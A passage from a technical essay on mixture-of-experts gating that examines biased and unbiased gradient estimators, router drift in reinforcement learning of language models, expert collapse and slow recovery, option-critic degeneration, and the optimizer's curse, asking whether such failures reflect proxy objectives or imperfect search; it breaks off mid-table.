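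Other failures in the same experiments look like bad search. Straight-through training with Gumbel noise fell from about 98 per cent accuracy to about 50 per cent when Kim lowered the temperature of the gradient to 0.05. At that temperature, almost the whole gradient goes to whichever operation the noise picked, so an unlucky early pick reinforces itself. Kim then tied the temperature to the nodes' confidence, keeping it high until they had settled on an operation, and accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent across the range of temperatures. The temperature here affects only the gradient, not the network's output, so the success of this fix suggests that the search was at fault.

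### A correct derivative that covers only the selected experts

Top-k selection raises a different problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the gradient for a gate that keeps a set T of experts and renormalises their weights. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \tilde{p}_j \,\big\langle \nabla_{\hat{y}} L,\; E_j(x) - \hat{y} \big\rangle & \text{if } j \in T \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin T \end{cases}$$

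The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is ordinary multiplication when the output is a single number. A selected expert's score goes up if moving the output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. An expert outside T gets zero gradient, however good it is.

This derivative is correct. Changing an unselected expert's score doesn't alter the output unless the change is large enough to alter the selected set. The formula therefore holds everywhere except at the boundaries where one expert replaces another in the set, and there the loss can jump. It is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J under a fixed top-k rule, but it contains no information about what would happen if the set changed.

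The earlier gate with outputs 2, 6 and 10 and a target of 5 illustrates the difference. With k = 2, the first two experts have weights 0.625 and 0.375, and the output is 3.5. The gradient moves weight from the first expert to the second, and if training continues undisturbed, the weights reach 0.25 and 0.75 and the output reaches the target. This requires the first expert's score to fall almost to that of the third. If the third expert's score had started only 0.15 higher, it would have displaced the first expert when the output was about 4.94. The output would then have jumped to 7.06 and the squared error from almost nothing to more than 4, with no sign of the jump in the gradient a step earlier.

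The example also has a flaw that *Peculiarities of Mixture-of-Expert Optimization* describes separately from the wrong objective. The gate uses one score per expert both to select experts and to weight them, so an expert that should contribute a little needs a low score and may not be selected. This limits which combinations of experts the gate can express, but doesn't create a second objective.

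Whether one calls the top-k gradient biased depends on J. Gong and colleagues define the objective as the expected loss when the gate draws a set I of experts at random with probability $\pi_\theta(I)$. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_I[L_I] = \mathbb{E}_I\big[(L_I - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(I) + \nabla_\theta L_I\big]$$

The first part makes the gate more likely to draw sets with a loss below the baseline b, so it affects which experts the gate selects. The second part adjusts the weights within the drawn set, and ordinary backpropagation computes only this part. Leaving out the first part gives a biased gradient estimate for this objective, but the same computation is exact for a gate that always takes the top k.

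Some engineers supply the missing information by running every expert during training. *DenseMixer*, a method that *ProbMoE* (2026) and *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describe, uses a straight-through estimator for the top-k step, so that the scores of unselected experts also receive a gradient. This introduces a new bias. In the example, the output of 3.5 is too low, so the estimator raises the score of the third expert, whose output of 10 is above average. But selecting that expert would make the answer worse. The estimator takes every expert into account, but only through a linear approximation of what each would contribute.

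### When tiny differences change the selection

The boundaries' practical importance depends on how often tokens are near them. Reinforcement learning of large language models offers some evidence of this frequency, because it often uses one program to generate responses and another to train on them. If the two programs use different numerical precision, or the weights change between generation and training, the gate can select different experts for the same token. Jin and colleagues call this router drift.

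One existing remedy records the experts selected during generation and reuses them in training. Jin and colleagues show that this changes the gradient. An expert that the current gate would select, but the recorded selection leaves out, gets no update from that token. This problem may not show up in the token probabilities. If two experts give identical outputs for a token, swapping one for the other leaves every probability unchanged but sends the learning signal to different weights. The replay method still optimises a definite objective, the training loss under the recorded selections, so its bias relative to the current gate's own selections belongs with the blended loss rather than the blind derivative.

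Their alternative does not change the current gate's selections and instead discards the responses with the most drift. For each response, they compare how often each layer used each expert in the two programs and average the differences over the layers. Among responses of similar length, they then drop the 8 per cent with the largest averages. They combined this filter with truncated importance sampling, which reweights tokens by the ratio of their probabilities under the two programs and caps the ratio. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The table gives each version's best accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of competition problems.

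| Test and training regime | GRPO alone | With replay | With reweighting | With reweighting and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1 update per batch | 77.7 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| AIME 2024, 16 updates per batch | 53.4 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 77.0 |
| AIME 2024, asynchronous | 63.4 | 68.7 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| AIME 2025, 1 update per batch | 65.2 | 65.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| AIME 2025, 16 updates per batch | 40.0 | 48.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
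| AIME 2025, asynchronous | 50.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

The filter makes little difference when each batch of responses is used for a single update, and more when the responses are stale. In asynchronous training it beat reweighting alone by an average of 5.5 points across the two tests, and replay by 4.5. However, the filter was combined with reweighting and replay was not, and on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, replay scored slightly higher in the asynchronous runs (53.9 against 53.0). The scores are also the best from each run, which favours unstable methods. Still, the results make it plausible that changes of selection, which the top-k gradient ignores, have effects large enough to matter.

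Router drift does not require the gate to have an objective other than J, because the gate's scores can be nearly the same in both programs and still fall on different sides of a boundary.

### Updates that are not the gradient of anything

For the remaining kind of bias, there is a simple mathematical test. Suppose an update has components $F_1, F_2, \ldots$, one for each parameter θ₁, θ₂ and so on. If the update is the gradient of some function and varies smoothly, then

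$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

for every pair of parameters, because the order in which one takes second derivatives makes no difference. If the equation fails at a single point, no function has that update as its gradient anywhere around the point.

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied the test to a standard shortcut in reinforcement learning. Many algorithms aim to maximise a discounted total of rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1. The correct gradient applies the discount both in the estimate of the rewards that follow each action and in an outer factor that gives later actions less weight. Most algorithms take the shortcut of leaving out the outer factor. All eight that Nota and Thomas reviewed did so, and only one of the eight papers describing them mentioned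 the omission.

Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state the agent continues with probability σ(θ₁) and otherwise stops, where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If it continues, it takes an action worth 1 with probability σ(θ₂), and otherwise gets nothing. The update without the outer factor is

$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

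The two cross-derivatives differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive everywhere. With γ = 0.5 and both parameters at 0, the derivatives are 0.031 and 0.063. Because the derivatives differ, the update is not the gradient of any function, including the discounted return.

Yet the update does no harm here. The discounted return is γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). Its gradient has the same first component as the update, and its second component is γ times the update's. For any γ above 0, both components of the update therefore raise the return, and the agent learns to continue and collect the reward. The second parameter in effect has a higher learning rate. This conclusion follows from Nota and Thomas's formulas, though they don't draw it for the example. They do remark that an update can increase an objective without being its gradient.

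A failed symmetry test therefore rules out only a second function that the update follows exactly. Training may still tend to raise some other quantity, which is all that the broad sense of optimisation used by Skalse and colleagues requires. Finding such a quantity requires other methods. In this example the obvious candidate is the return itself.

A second example in the same paper, easily confused with the first, ends badly. It has a single parameter, so the agent takes action a₁ with the same probability p in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, a₁ is better by 2. In the second, its immediate reward is 4 lower, but it leads to a later reward of 100, while the alternative leads to a large loss. Without the outer factor, the update is −2p(1−p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. So p falls towards 0, and the agent's discounted return approaches −1 and its undiscounted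 return −99, the worst possible values of both.

That update is the gradient of a function, called its potential. Every continuous update of a single parameter has a potential, so the existence of one doesn't show that the agent has a second objective. But here the potential, −2p, can be described independently of the update. Apart from a constant, it is the expected total of the first two rewards. The shortcut maximises this total, whereas the discounted objective counts only the first reward and the undiscounted objective counts them all. The agent therefore has a second objective that nobody chose, and pursues it at the expense of the two that someone might have chosen. This example illustrates proxy optimisation better than the one that proves the paper's main theorem.

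### The same test applied to gates

Nota and Thomas note that the shortcut is harmless when an episode has only one step, so the omitted discount makes no difference to a gate that routes each input once. But their analysis shows that the asymmetry arises because the shortcut treats the frequency of each state as fixed, although the policy influences it. Backpropagation through a randomly drawn set of experts similarly treats the probability of each draw as fixed, although the gate sets it.

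Whether the resulting update has a potential depends on how many experts the gate draws. For example, a gate might draw one of two frozen experts, which output 1 and 2, and multiply that expert's output by its probability of being drawn. The target is 1. If q is the second expert's probability, the possible outputs are 1 − q and 2q. The average squared loss is $3q^3 - 3q^2 + q$, which is lowest at q = 0, where the gate always uses the accurate expert. Backpropagation alone gives an average derivative of $6q^2 - 2q$, so the update has the potential $2q^3 - q^2$, which is lowest at q = 1/3. A gate that starts at q = 0.1 moves up to 1/3, and its average loss rises from 0.07 to 0.11.

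With two experts, a potential exists because one number describes the gate. A potential also exists for any number of frozen experts, because each expert's contribution depends only on its own probability and can be integrated separately. This biased estimator therefore supplies a second objective, whose formula can be written down in advance from the experts' outputs. No engineer would recognise this objective as a goal, but training increases it, and it forms a hackable pair with J.

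With sets of two experts, there is no longer a potential. One example has expert outputs of +1, −1 and 0.5, a target of 0, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with pairs drawn without replacement and reweighted to sum to one. The cross-derivatives for the first two scores differ by about 0.07, because the probability of drawing a pair depends on the third expert's score but the loss of that pair doesn't. Plain backpropagation through random draws of several experts is therefore not, in general, gradient descent on any function. These are small calculations with frozen experts, and none of the works cited here reports them, but they suggest that a minor design choice can determine whether a second objective exists.

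*GRIN* (2024) describes conventional training as treating the gradient that flows through the experts' weights as a proxy for the gradient of the routing decision. This common use of "proxy" is misleading here because replacing a gradient does not necessarily replace the objective.

### Biased and unbiased training compared

An unbiased estimate avoids these complications. The standard one is REINFORCE, which draws an expert, observes the loss, and shifts the expert's probability in proportion to the difference between the loss and a baseline. It needs no derivative of the selection. Its average is the exact gradient of the expected loss, but individual estimates can be very noisy.

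Kool, Maddison and Mnih (2021) made an early direct comparison of gradient estimators for mixtures of experts in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts*. They used a small task in which two linear experts and a gate with one input had to fit 100 noisy points on a line that breaks at 0.5. About three quarters of the points belong to one expert, but each expert could handle at most half of the batch in each training step. Large systems use this limit to keep their hardware evenly busy. They ran every method ten times and counted the task as solved if the squared error fell below 0.02.

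The best method sampled experts freely from the gate, skipped the points that exceeded an expert's limit, and gave the remaining points more weight to correct for the skipping. This estimator is unbiased, and it solved the task as reliably as training without a limit. Leaving out the correction made the estimator biased and less robust. But a second unbiased method, which sampled perfectly balanced assignments, also did worse, because its correction factors added too much noise.

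Kool and colleagues also tried the method used in large models, which multiplies the selected expert's output by its probability and trains the gate by backpropagation. It succeeded only with an additional balancing loss, balanced draws, and little randomness in the selection. REINFORCE succeeded with or without the balancing loss. Every method failed when the balancing loss was strong, because the correct solution uses the experts unevenly. The experiment doesn't show why multiplying by the probability needed those three conditions to succeed. The gate may have optimised a surrogate like the one calculated above, or it may have stopped selecting one expert too early to recover. Testing these explanations would require changing the estimator and the amount of exploration separately.

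Later work has mostly tried to get a better gradient without the noise of REINFORCE. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) observes that typical training neglects the gradient of the routing decision and introduces SparseMixer, which approximates that gradient with methods for solving differential equations. Training with SparseMixer converged up to twice as fast. In three pretraining settings, the standard mixture did worse than an ordinary network without experts, while mixtures trained with SparseMixer did consistently better. *GRIN* extends the method. REINFORCE is still used where the system already learns from rewards. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent's gate with it and keeps a straight-through estimator only for a penalty on switching experts. Replacing that estimator with Gumbel-softmax changed the success rate from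 93.8 to 93.6 per cent, so the bias in the penalty's gradient hardly mattered.

The experiment by Gong and colleagues is the most informative successor to the 2021 comparison because it varies the bias continuously. They multiply the part of the gradient that concerns selection by a number λ. At λ = 1 the estimate is unbiased for their objective, and at λ = 0 only backpropagation through the drawn set remains. They trained small language models from scratch on 820 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with between 8 and 128 experts. With three of 128 experts selected, the best value of λ lay strictly between 0 and 1. Its perplexity was 2.0 points lower than at λ = 0 and 7.0 points lower than at λ = 1. The pattern was the same for other numbers of experts.

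So the unbiased gate was the worse of the two extremes, by about five points. Its only objective was the intended one, so its shortfall can only be a failure of search. The paper's convergence bound is consistent with this. In the bound, the effect of noise shrinks as training goes on while the effect of bias remains, so an unbiased estimate should eventually do better, but these runs ended long before that. At λ = 0 the update is of the kind that has no potential in the three-expert example, yet it produced better models than the exact gradient did. Bias in the estimate therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a gate is optimising a proxy, or even whether it will do badly on J.

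## Local optima and poor exploration: a gate that stops short on the right objective

Even an exact gradient of J doesn't guarantee a good gate. The most familiar failure is collapse, which Rosenbaum and colleagues explain as a feedback loop. Early in training, one expert has a small lead because its random starting weights happen to suit the data or because it earns more reward at that stage. The gate selects it more often, the extra training improves it and widens its lead, and the gate then selects it even more. Eventually the gate sends nearly every input to that expert, and no other looks promising.

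### How an early lead becomes a trap

In the two-line example, two of the three experts start with such large errors that the gate trains them only when it explores. The third ends up fitting a single line to both groups.

A simpler invented example shows what an escape would take. Half the targets are +1 and half are −1, the gate can distinguish the two groups, and each expert outputs a constant. The constants start at 0, 3 and −4. The first expert has a squared error of 1 on every point. The second has errors of 4 on the +1 group and 16 on the −1 group, and the third has errors of 25 and 9. The gate sends every point to the first expert because it has the lowest error on both groups. That expert then trains equally on both groups, so its constant stays at 0. The average loss stays at 1, although two experts could reduce it to 0 if each handled one group.

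Suppose the gate now tries the second expert four times, alternating between the groups, and each try moves the expert's output a tenth of the way to the target. The output falls from 3 to 1.95. Its squared error on the upper group is now 0.90, so it beats the first expert there, and the loop starts to favour it. But the squared error over the four tries totals 31, compared with 4 if the gate had used the first expert. Rosenbaum and colleagues write that only "prolonged additional, poorly rewarded exploration" frees a gate from this state.

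### Collapse in the experiments of 2019

Rosenbaum and colleagues observed collapse on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, and the results depended heavily on the network's design. In one design, each layer had its own gate, which received only that layer's input. Most gates trained with policy gradients, which estimate how the expected reward changes with the gate's weights, collapsed. Gates trained with Q-learning or advantage learning, which estimate each expert's reward and mostly select the best, kept using several experts. But accuracy stayed about 30 per cent below that of networks whose gates also received a label for the image's group of classes.

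In another design, a first gate assigned each image to one of several further gates. With almost every training method, routing collapsed within ten passes through the data, yet accuracy matched that of an ordinary network without routing. The networks were small, and Rosenbaum and colleagues describe most of the results as qualitative, so the results are better evidence that collapse happens than of how much it harms a modern model.

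Collapse can also come from a second objective. In an earlier version of the method, the gate received an extra reward for selecting experts it had recently selected often. This was meant to make different kinds of input share experts, but Rosenbaum and colleagues note that it can make the selection collapse. Such a gate is optimising a proxy, just like a gate with a strong load-balancing loss. Its selection would look as lopsided as if it were caught in the loop, so we can't identify the cause from the collapse alone.

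### Why a neglected expert recovers slowly

If the neglected expert becomes the better one, perhaps because the data changed, an exact gradient favours it, but its probability can stay low for a long time. Xu and colleagues trace the delay to the softmax.

The simplest case has two fixed experts and a gate with a single score z, which gives the better expert the probability p = σ(z). The better expert's loss is lower by 0.4, so the expected loss is a constant minus 0.4p. Near 0 or 1, a change in the score barely moves the probability, so the gradient for the score is only 0.4p(1−p). The same factor p(1−p) applies again when the change in the score becomes a change in the probability:

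$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.4\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At p = 0.5 the probability rises about 640 times as fast as at p = 0.01. Integrating the equation gives the time to get from a starting probability ε to 0.5:

$$T = \frac{1}{0.4}\left[\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} + 2\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right]$$

The gate takes about 270 units of time to reach 0.5 from 0.01, and about 2,530 from 0.001. The rise from 0.01 to 0.02 takes almost half of the 270 units, while the rise from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 33. If the gate has a separate score for each expert, as in the equations of Xu and colleagues, both scores move, which halves all these times.

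Xu and colleagues also compare the softmax gate with two other ways of following the same advantage. Entropic mirror descent, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adjusting scores, has the factor p(1−p) only once. Direct steps on the probabilities don't have it at all. With an advantage of 0.4, the times to reach 0.5 are:

| Starting probability | Single softmax score | Entropic mirror descent | Direct steps |
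|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 270 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 2,530 | 17.3 | 2.5 |

All three methods have the same objective and converge to a gate that always selects the better expert. When that expert starts with a probability of 0.001, one method takes a thousand times as long as another. The calculation contains no competing objective that could explain the difference. If training stopped at time 200, a softmax gate that started at 0.01 would still give the better expert a probability of only about 0.04. It would strongly favour the wrong expert even though J had risen throughout training.

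With more than two experts, the recovery can be faster. For a neglected expert with probability x, Xu and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + x\Big(1+\sum_k w_k^2\Big)\Delta$$

$w_k$ is the share of the remaining probability that goes to expert k, and Δ is the neglected expert's advantage over the weighted average of the others. Λ is a covariance, which is positive when the gate gives its largest weights to the worst of the other experts. In that case the favourite's score falls and frees probability for the rest, so a neglected expert can rise even if it is no better than that average. With two experts, Λ is zero because there is only one other expert.

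The recovery time depends on how Γ behaves as x gets small. If Γ stays roughly constant all the way to the threshold, the time grows only with log(1/ε). If Γ shrinks in proportion to x^α, the time grows as ε^−α, and the two-expert gate is the case α = 1. How long an expert stays neglected therefore depends on what the gate does with the other experts as well as on the neglected expert's own probability.

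### What changes when the experts keep learning

Xu and colleagues analyse a soft gate with freely trainable expert outputs. They prove that if all inputs share one target and the experts learn at any positive speed, the blend converges to the target and every expert's probability converges to a value above zero. Expert training therefore prevents complete collapse in this setting, although it might be expected to make collapse permanent because an unused expert doesn't improve.

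That guarantee is weak in practice. In the earlier example (outputs of 2, 6 and 10, a target of 5, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the theorem's lower bound on the third expert's probability is about one in 12 million if the experts learn as fast as the gate, and below 10^−65 if they learn ten times more slowly. Xu and colleagues also show that, over any given length of time, a gate with slow enough experts follows almost the same path as one with fixed experts. The gate can therefore look collapsed throughout a training run even though none of its probabilities would reach zero in the limit.

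A probability near zero is not always a fault, because the best blend of fixed experts may leave some of them out. Xu and colleagues tested three experts at the corners of a triangle with a target outside it, where the best blend uses only two of them. They started the gate from 600 random settings, and by time 2,000 it had settled on the right pair in 578. In this model, any point where the gradient vanishes and all probabilities are positive is optimal. The other 22 runs were therefore still converging, not stuck at a bad compromise between the three experts. They were probably slow because they had started close to an edge where the softmax moves slowly.

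A model in which all inputs share a target can't represent the two-line problem, where the experts should specialise. But a similar calculation for a sampling gate suggests that collapse isn't quite permanent in that problem either. Under exact gradients, the probability of an expert that remains worse by a fixed amount falls roughly in inverse proportion to time. The total training it receives is proportional to the sum of its probability over time, which grows without limit, but only logarithmically. In the example with outputs 0, 3 and −4, the second expert would eventually improve enough to take over the upper group. If the experts learn slowly, this would take far longer than any real training run. For practical purposes the gate is in a local optimum, although strictly it is on a very long and nearly flat slope.

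### Slowing recovery in a transformer

The formulas may not apply to real networks, which have many inputs, shared weights and optimisers that rescale gradients. Xu and colleagues therefore ran paired experiments on a six-layer transformer with 50 to 55 million parameters. Each layer had eight experts, and the gate selected two per token. They trained the model to predict the next token of news articles, with no balancing loss and no noise in the gate.

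After about 30,000 training steps, the researchers picked two experts in each of the four middle layers. The target expert was the least used among those with an average probability of at least 0.05, and the comparator was the most used of the rest. They suppressed the target for 1,024 steps, then shifted its score to give it an average probability of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04. From each state, they trained two copies on the same data in the same order. They trained the first copy normally. For the second, they took the class of article on which the gate used the target most, and replaced that class's gradients for the target and the comparator with the average of the two, so that the class no longer pushed the two experts' scores apart.

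An expert counted as recovered when its average probability was at least 0.05 at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart. The table gives the percentage of experts that recovered within 1,024 steps, averaged over 16 random seeds and four layers. For the delay, an expert that didn't recover counts as taking the full 1,024 steps.

| Starting probability | Normal training | Gradient difference removed | Average delay in steps |
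|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 23.4 | 17.2 | 33 |
| 0.02 | 57.8 | 39.1 | 62 |
| 0.04 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 68 |

Over all starting points, the average recovery time rose from 796 to 840 steps (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 31 to 58). In a second set of eight seeds, where each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps (interval, 40 to 81).

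The normally trained copies are more informative about proxies than the other half of the experiment because they had only the task loss to optimise. Nearly nine in ten of their experts that started at 0.005 still failed to regain a probability of 0.05, so poor recovery doesn't require a second objective. The steep dependence on the starting point also fits the theory, but it doesn't confirm a particular power law, and the equations don't account for how the optimiser (AdamW) rescales small gradients.

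The comparison between the copies is harder to interpret. It suggests that part of the recovery comes from the task gradient's preference for the target over the comparator. But Xu and colleagues didn't remove an equally large piece of gradient in some other direction, so any disturbance of that size might have had a similar effect. After the runs, they chose average recovery time as their summary measure, and they used the same 512 text sequences to select the experts and to measure their recovery. The experiment also measured an expert's probability, so it doesn't show that the recovered experts improved J.

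### Early collapse in robot learning

*VER* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports a collapse that happened while the experts were frozen. The system controls robots from camera images. It first trains six vision experts in each of three layers to imitate well-known image models, then freezes them. For each robot task, it trains a small gate, which selects two experts per layer for each image patch, together with a new and much larger network that turns the experts' output into actions.

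The gate learns faster than the large network. The network starts out random, so chance determines which experts look useful, and the gate commits to a few before the network has learned anything. An unselected expert still gets a small gradient in this design, but that gradient doesn't contain the expert's own output, so it carries no information about whether the expert would help. Wang and colleagues trained the gate from ten random seeds on each of two simulated tasks. In some runs, the rate at which the gate used each expert stopped changing after 10 or 20 passes through the data. Different seeds ended with different experts.

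The proposed remedy, Curriculum Top-K Annealing, starts with all six experts active and gradually reduces the number to two. Over ten seeds, it raised the average success rate from 47.6 to 56.4 per cent on a task where a robot hand moves a ball to a target. On a task where the hand turns a pen, the rate rose from 78.0 to 80.8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The final choice of experts also became more similar across seeds.

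The finished system still selects two experts and the task loss is the same, so the remedy works on the search. It gives the gate information about all the experts, and it gives the large network time to learn before the gate has to select only two. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The dependence on the random seed also points towards poor search, because a gate optimising a definite second objective would more often end up with the same result. This evidence is only suggestive, since a second objective can also have several local optima.

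### Why this counts as imperfect search

The main argument for the label is short. If the gate's weights θ and the experts' weights φ both follow the exact gradient of J, the experts at relative speed η, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2 + \eta\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Both terms are squares, so J never falls, whether the experts learn (η above zero) or stay fixed (η = 0). Xu and colleagues derive the equivalent result for their model. When a gate collapses on this path, J rises more slowly than it could or stops rising, but it is not reduced in exchange for something else.

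Real training takes finite steps on noisy batches, so J sometimes falls. J can also jump when a hard selection switches from one expert to another. Neither effect consistently pushes the gate in a direction other than the gradient of J.

But J can also rise under proxy optimisation, as the example of happiness and beauty showed. The better reason to call these failures imperfect search is that the update is the gradient of J alone.

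The favourite expert's share of the inputs grows during a collapse, but that share is not a hidden objective, because training increases it only while doing so also increases J. In the two-expert gate, once the neglected expert is better, shifting inputs to it increases J, so the favourite's share falls at every moment, however slowly.

### Options that collapse because the objective favours it

Some collapses have causes other than poor search. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the policy that selects among options is similar to a gate. Each option is itself a policy that keeps control for several steps, until a learned termination rule ends it. The option-critic method learns the options, the termination rule and the selection policy from reward alone. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes how this method can degenerate. Options may shrink until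 each lasts a single step, or one option may run through every episode.

Bacon and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, explained this by noting that single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind. They added a cost for switching. Suppose that in the present state the current option is worth 9 and switching is worth 10. Without the cost, training makes termination more likely, because switching gains 1. A cost of 2 turns that gain into a loss of 1, so training makes termination less likely.

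*When Do Options Help?* (2026) argues that the drift towards constant termination is a property of the objective itself, and calls such remedies stopgaps. The drift is to be expected because an agent that stops can select the same option again. If it always selects the best option, stopping never lowers the expected reward and sometimes raises it. Better search would therefore make the options shorter.

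In this case the designer wants options that last, because long options were the reason for using the method, but J doesn't measure how long they last. J is therefore a proxy for what the designer wants, rather than the goal that some other proxy has replaced. A gate's designer can be in the same position if they want specialised experts for a reason other than raising J, perhaps to make the model easier to understand, and J is just as high without them.

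A single option that runs throughout looks more like the result of early leads reinforcing themselves, so the two kinds of degeneration may need different diagnoses. *When Do Options Help?* also reports a failure inside the options. When the softmax temperature is very low, an option's own policy can commit to one action after a single update, and other options then compensate. This is also premature commitment, but the compensation makes it harder to detect from the total reward.

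### Is present performance a short-sighted proxy?

The argument for imperfect search depends on J being the same objective throughout training. But the gate learns to raise J with the experts as they currently are, while the engineer wants J to be high at the end of training. One could call J with the current experts a short-sighted proxy for J at the end.

Rosenbaum and colleagues discuss experts that learn at different speeds, the clearest case in which the best expert now may not be the best after training. In an invented example, expert A has a loss of 0.5 and can't improve. Expert B has a loss of 1, which halves with every ten inputs it trains on. A gate that always selects the expert with the lowest current loss keeps choosing A and ends with a loss of 0.5. If 100 inputs remain and the gate sends them all to B, the final loss is about 0.001.

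The conflict can be written down exactly. Suppose the gate keeps its weights θ while the experts train for T more steps and reach the weights φ_T, which depend on θ because the gate decides what each expert trains on. The effect of θ on the final value of J is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta, \phi_T(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi_T}\,\frac{d\phi_T}{d\theta}$$

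Ordinary training uses only the first term, and evaluates it with the current experts instead of the later ones. The second term is the value of a selection for training the expert. Omitting it resembles the shortcut that Nota and Thomas examined.

On this view, the gate appears to meet all three conditions for proxy optimisation. Present J and final J can both be defined before training, and a shift from B to A raises present J but lowers final J. Training optimises present J, and final J ends up lower as a result. A manager who always gives each job to whoever is currently best at it has a similar problem, because nobody else learns to do it.

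The objection covers too much. It would make every local optimum a case of proxy optimisation, because any method that follows a local slope and stops on a low hill could be said to use its current height as a proxy for the height it will finally reach. A defender could answer that a gate is special because its choices change the experts, and so change its own problem. But the experts' weights are also arguments of J. When one procedure trains both parts, it climbs a single fixed function of θ and φ, and the problem appears to change only if one looks at the gate separately.

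An engineer also cannot remove the proxy from this training and keep the objective, as one can with a balancing loss by setting its strength to zero and comparing the results. Final J has no usable gradient of its own, because computing one would require knowing how good each expert will become. For this reason, Rosenbaum and colleagues call finding the best selections during training an open problem.

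Their account of collapse describes the gate's mistake in two ways, and the objection fits only one. The first is that the gate "overestimates the expected reward of a selection". If it overestimates the present reward, it isn't climbing present J correctly, so short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation. They give a related example in which the error comes from outdated information. An expert that performed badly on one kind of input has since improved by training on another kind, but the gate's estimate for the first kind doesn't reflect the improvement. The gate therefore avoids an expert that is already better, and may stay locked into its choice. An accurate estimate of present reward would fix this mistake, even if the gate still ignored future reward.

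The other description is that the gate "correctly believes" that one expert is better at a given time. This is what happens in the two-line example, and the objection depends on it. The two descriptions are less contradictory than they look, because Rosenbaum and colleagues include an expert that really earns more early in training among the causes of overestimation. In that case, the gate's estimate is accurate for the present and would be wrong only if read as a forecast.

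The objection therefore succeeds only if the gate's ranking is correct for the present experts. Even a correct ranking may be of little use, as the robot gate shows. Its experts never change, but their usefulness changes as the large network learns, so a ranking based on a random network contains almost no information about how useful they will be later.

The later objective must also be specified precisely. With 8 inputs left instead of 100, expert B would end with a loss of 0.57, and choosing A would be right by both standards. Someone who calls present J a proxy has to fix the length of training and the experts' training method beforehand. Otherwise they can always pick a length that makes the gate's choice wrong.

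Finally, optimising present J harder has to make the final result worse. Some evidence suggests that it does. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that slowing the gate's learning stabilised early training, and Wang and colleagues blame a gate that adapts faster than the rest of the system. But a slower gate also averages over more noise and explores for longer, since its probabilities take longer to become extreme. Neither experiment varied how well the gate maximised present J while holding exploration and noise constant.

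The objection is most convincing when the gate is a separate learner with its own reward and algorithm, as in the networks of Rosenbaum and colleagues, where the gate is trained by Q-learning and the experts by backpropagation. When a language model is trained entirely by gradient descent on one loss, there is less reason to think the gate has a short-sighted objective of its own. Its search is still short-sighted, because it doesn't account for what an expert could become.

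## Choosing by noisy estimates: when selection favours the errors

A Q-learning gate mostly selects the expert with the highest estimated reward. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an expert is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive. This case is harder to classify than a local optimum because the gate maximises a quantity other than J, but that quantity is a measurement of J.

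Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the effect for people who rank options by estimated value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option i and $\mu_i$ its true value, let a be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_a - \mu_a \;\ge\; V_a - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

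The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than $V_a$. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased, so the winner's overestimate, on the left, averages zero or more.

The overestimate can be large. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal value, each estimated with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises the average overestimate in this case from 0.22 to 0.54.

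### One good expert and its rivals

An invented example shows what this costs a gate. One expert is worth 0.5, and the gate knows this exactly. The other experts are all worth 0, but the gate has only one estimate of each, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. It selects a rival whenever any rival's estimate exceeds 0.5. A single rival's estimate stays below 0.5 with probability 0.691, so with n rivals the gate errs with probability

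$$1 - 0.691^n$$

and each error costs 0.5.

| Rivals | Wrong choices | Average loss | Average winning estimate | Average true value of the choice | True value of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
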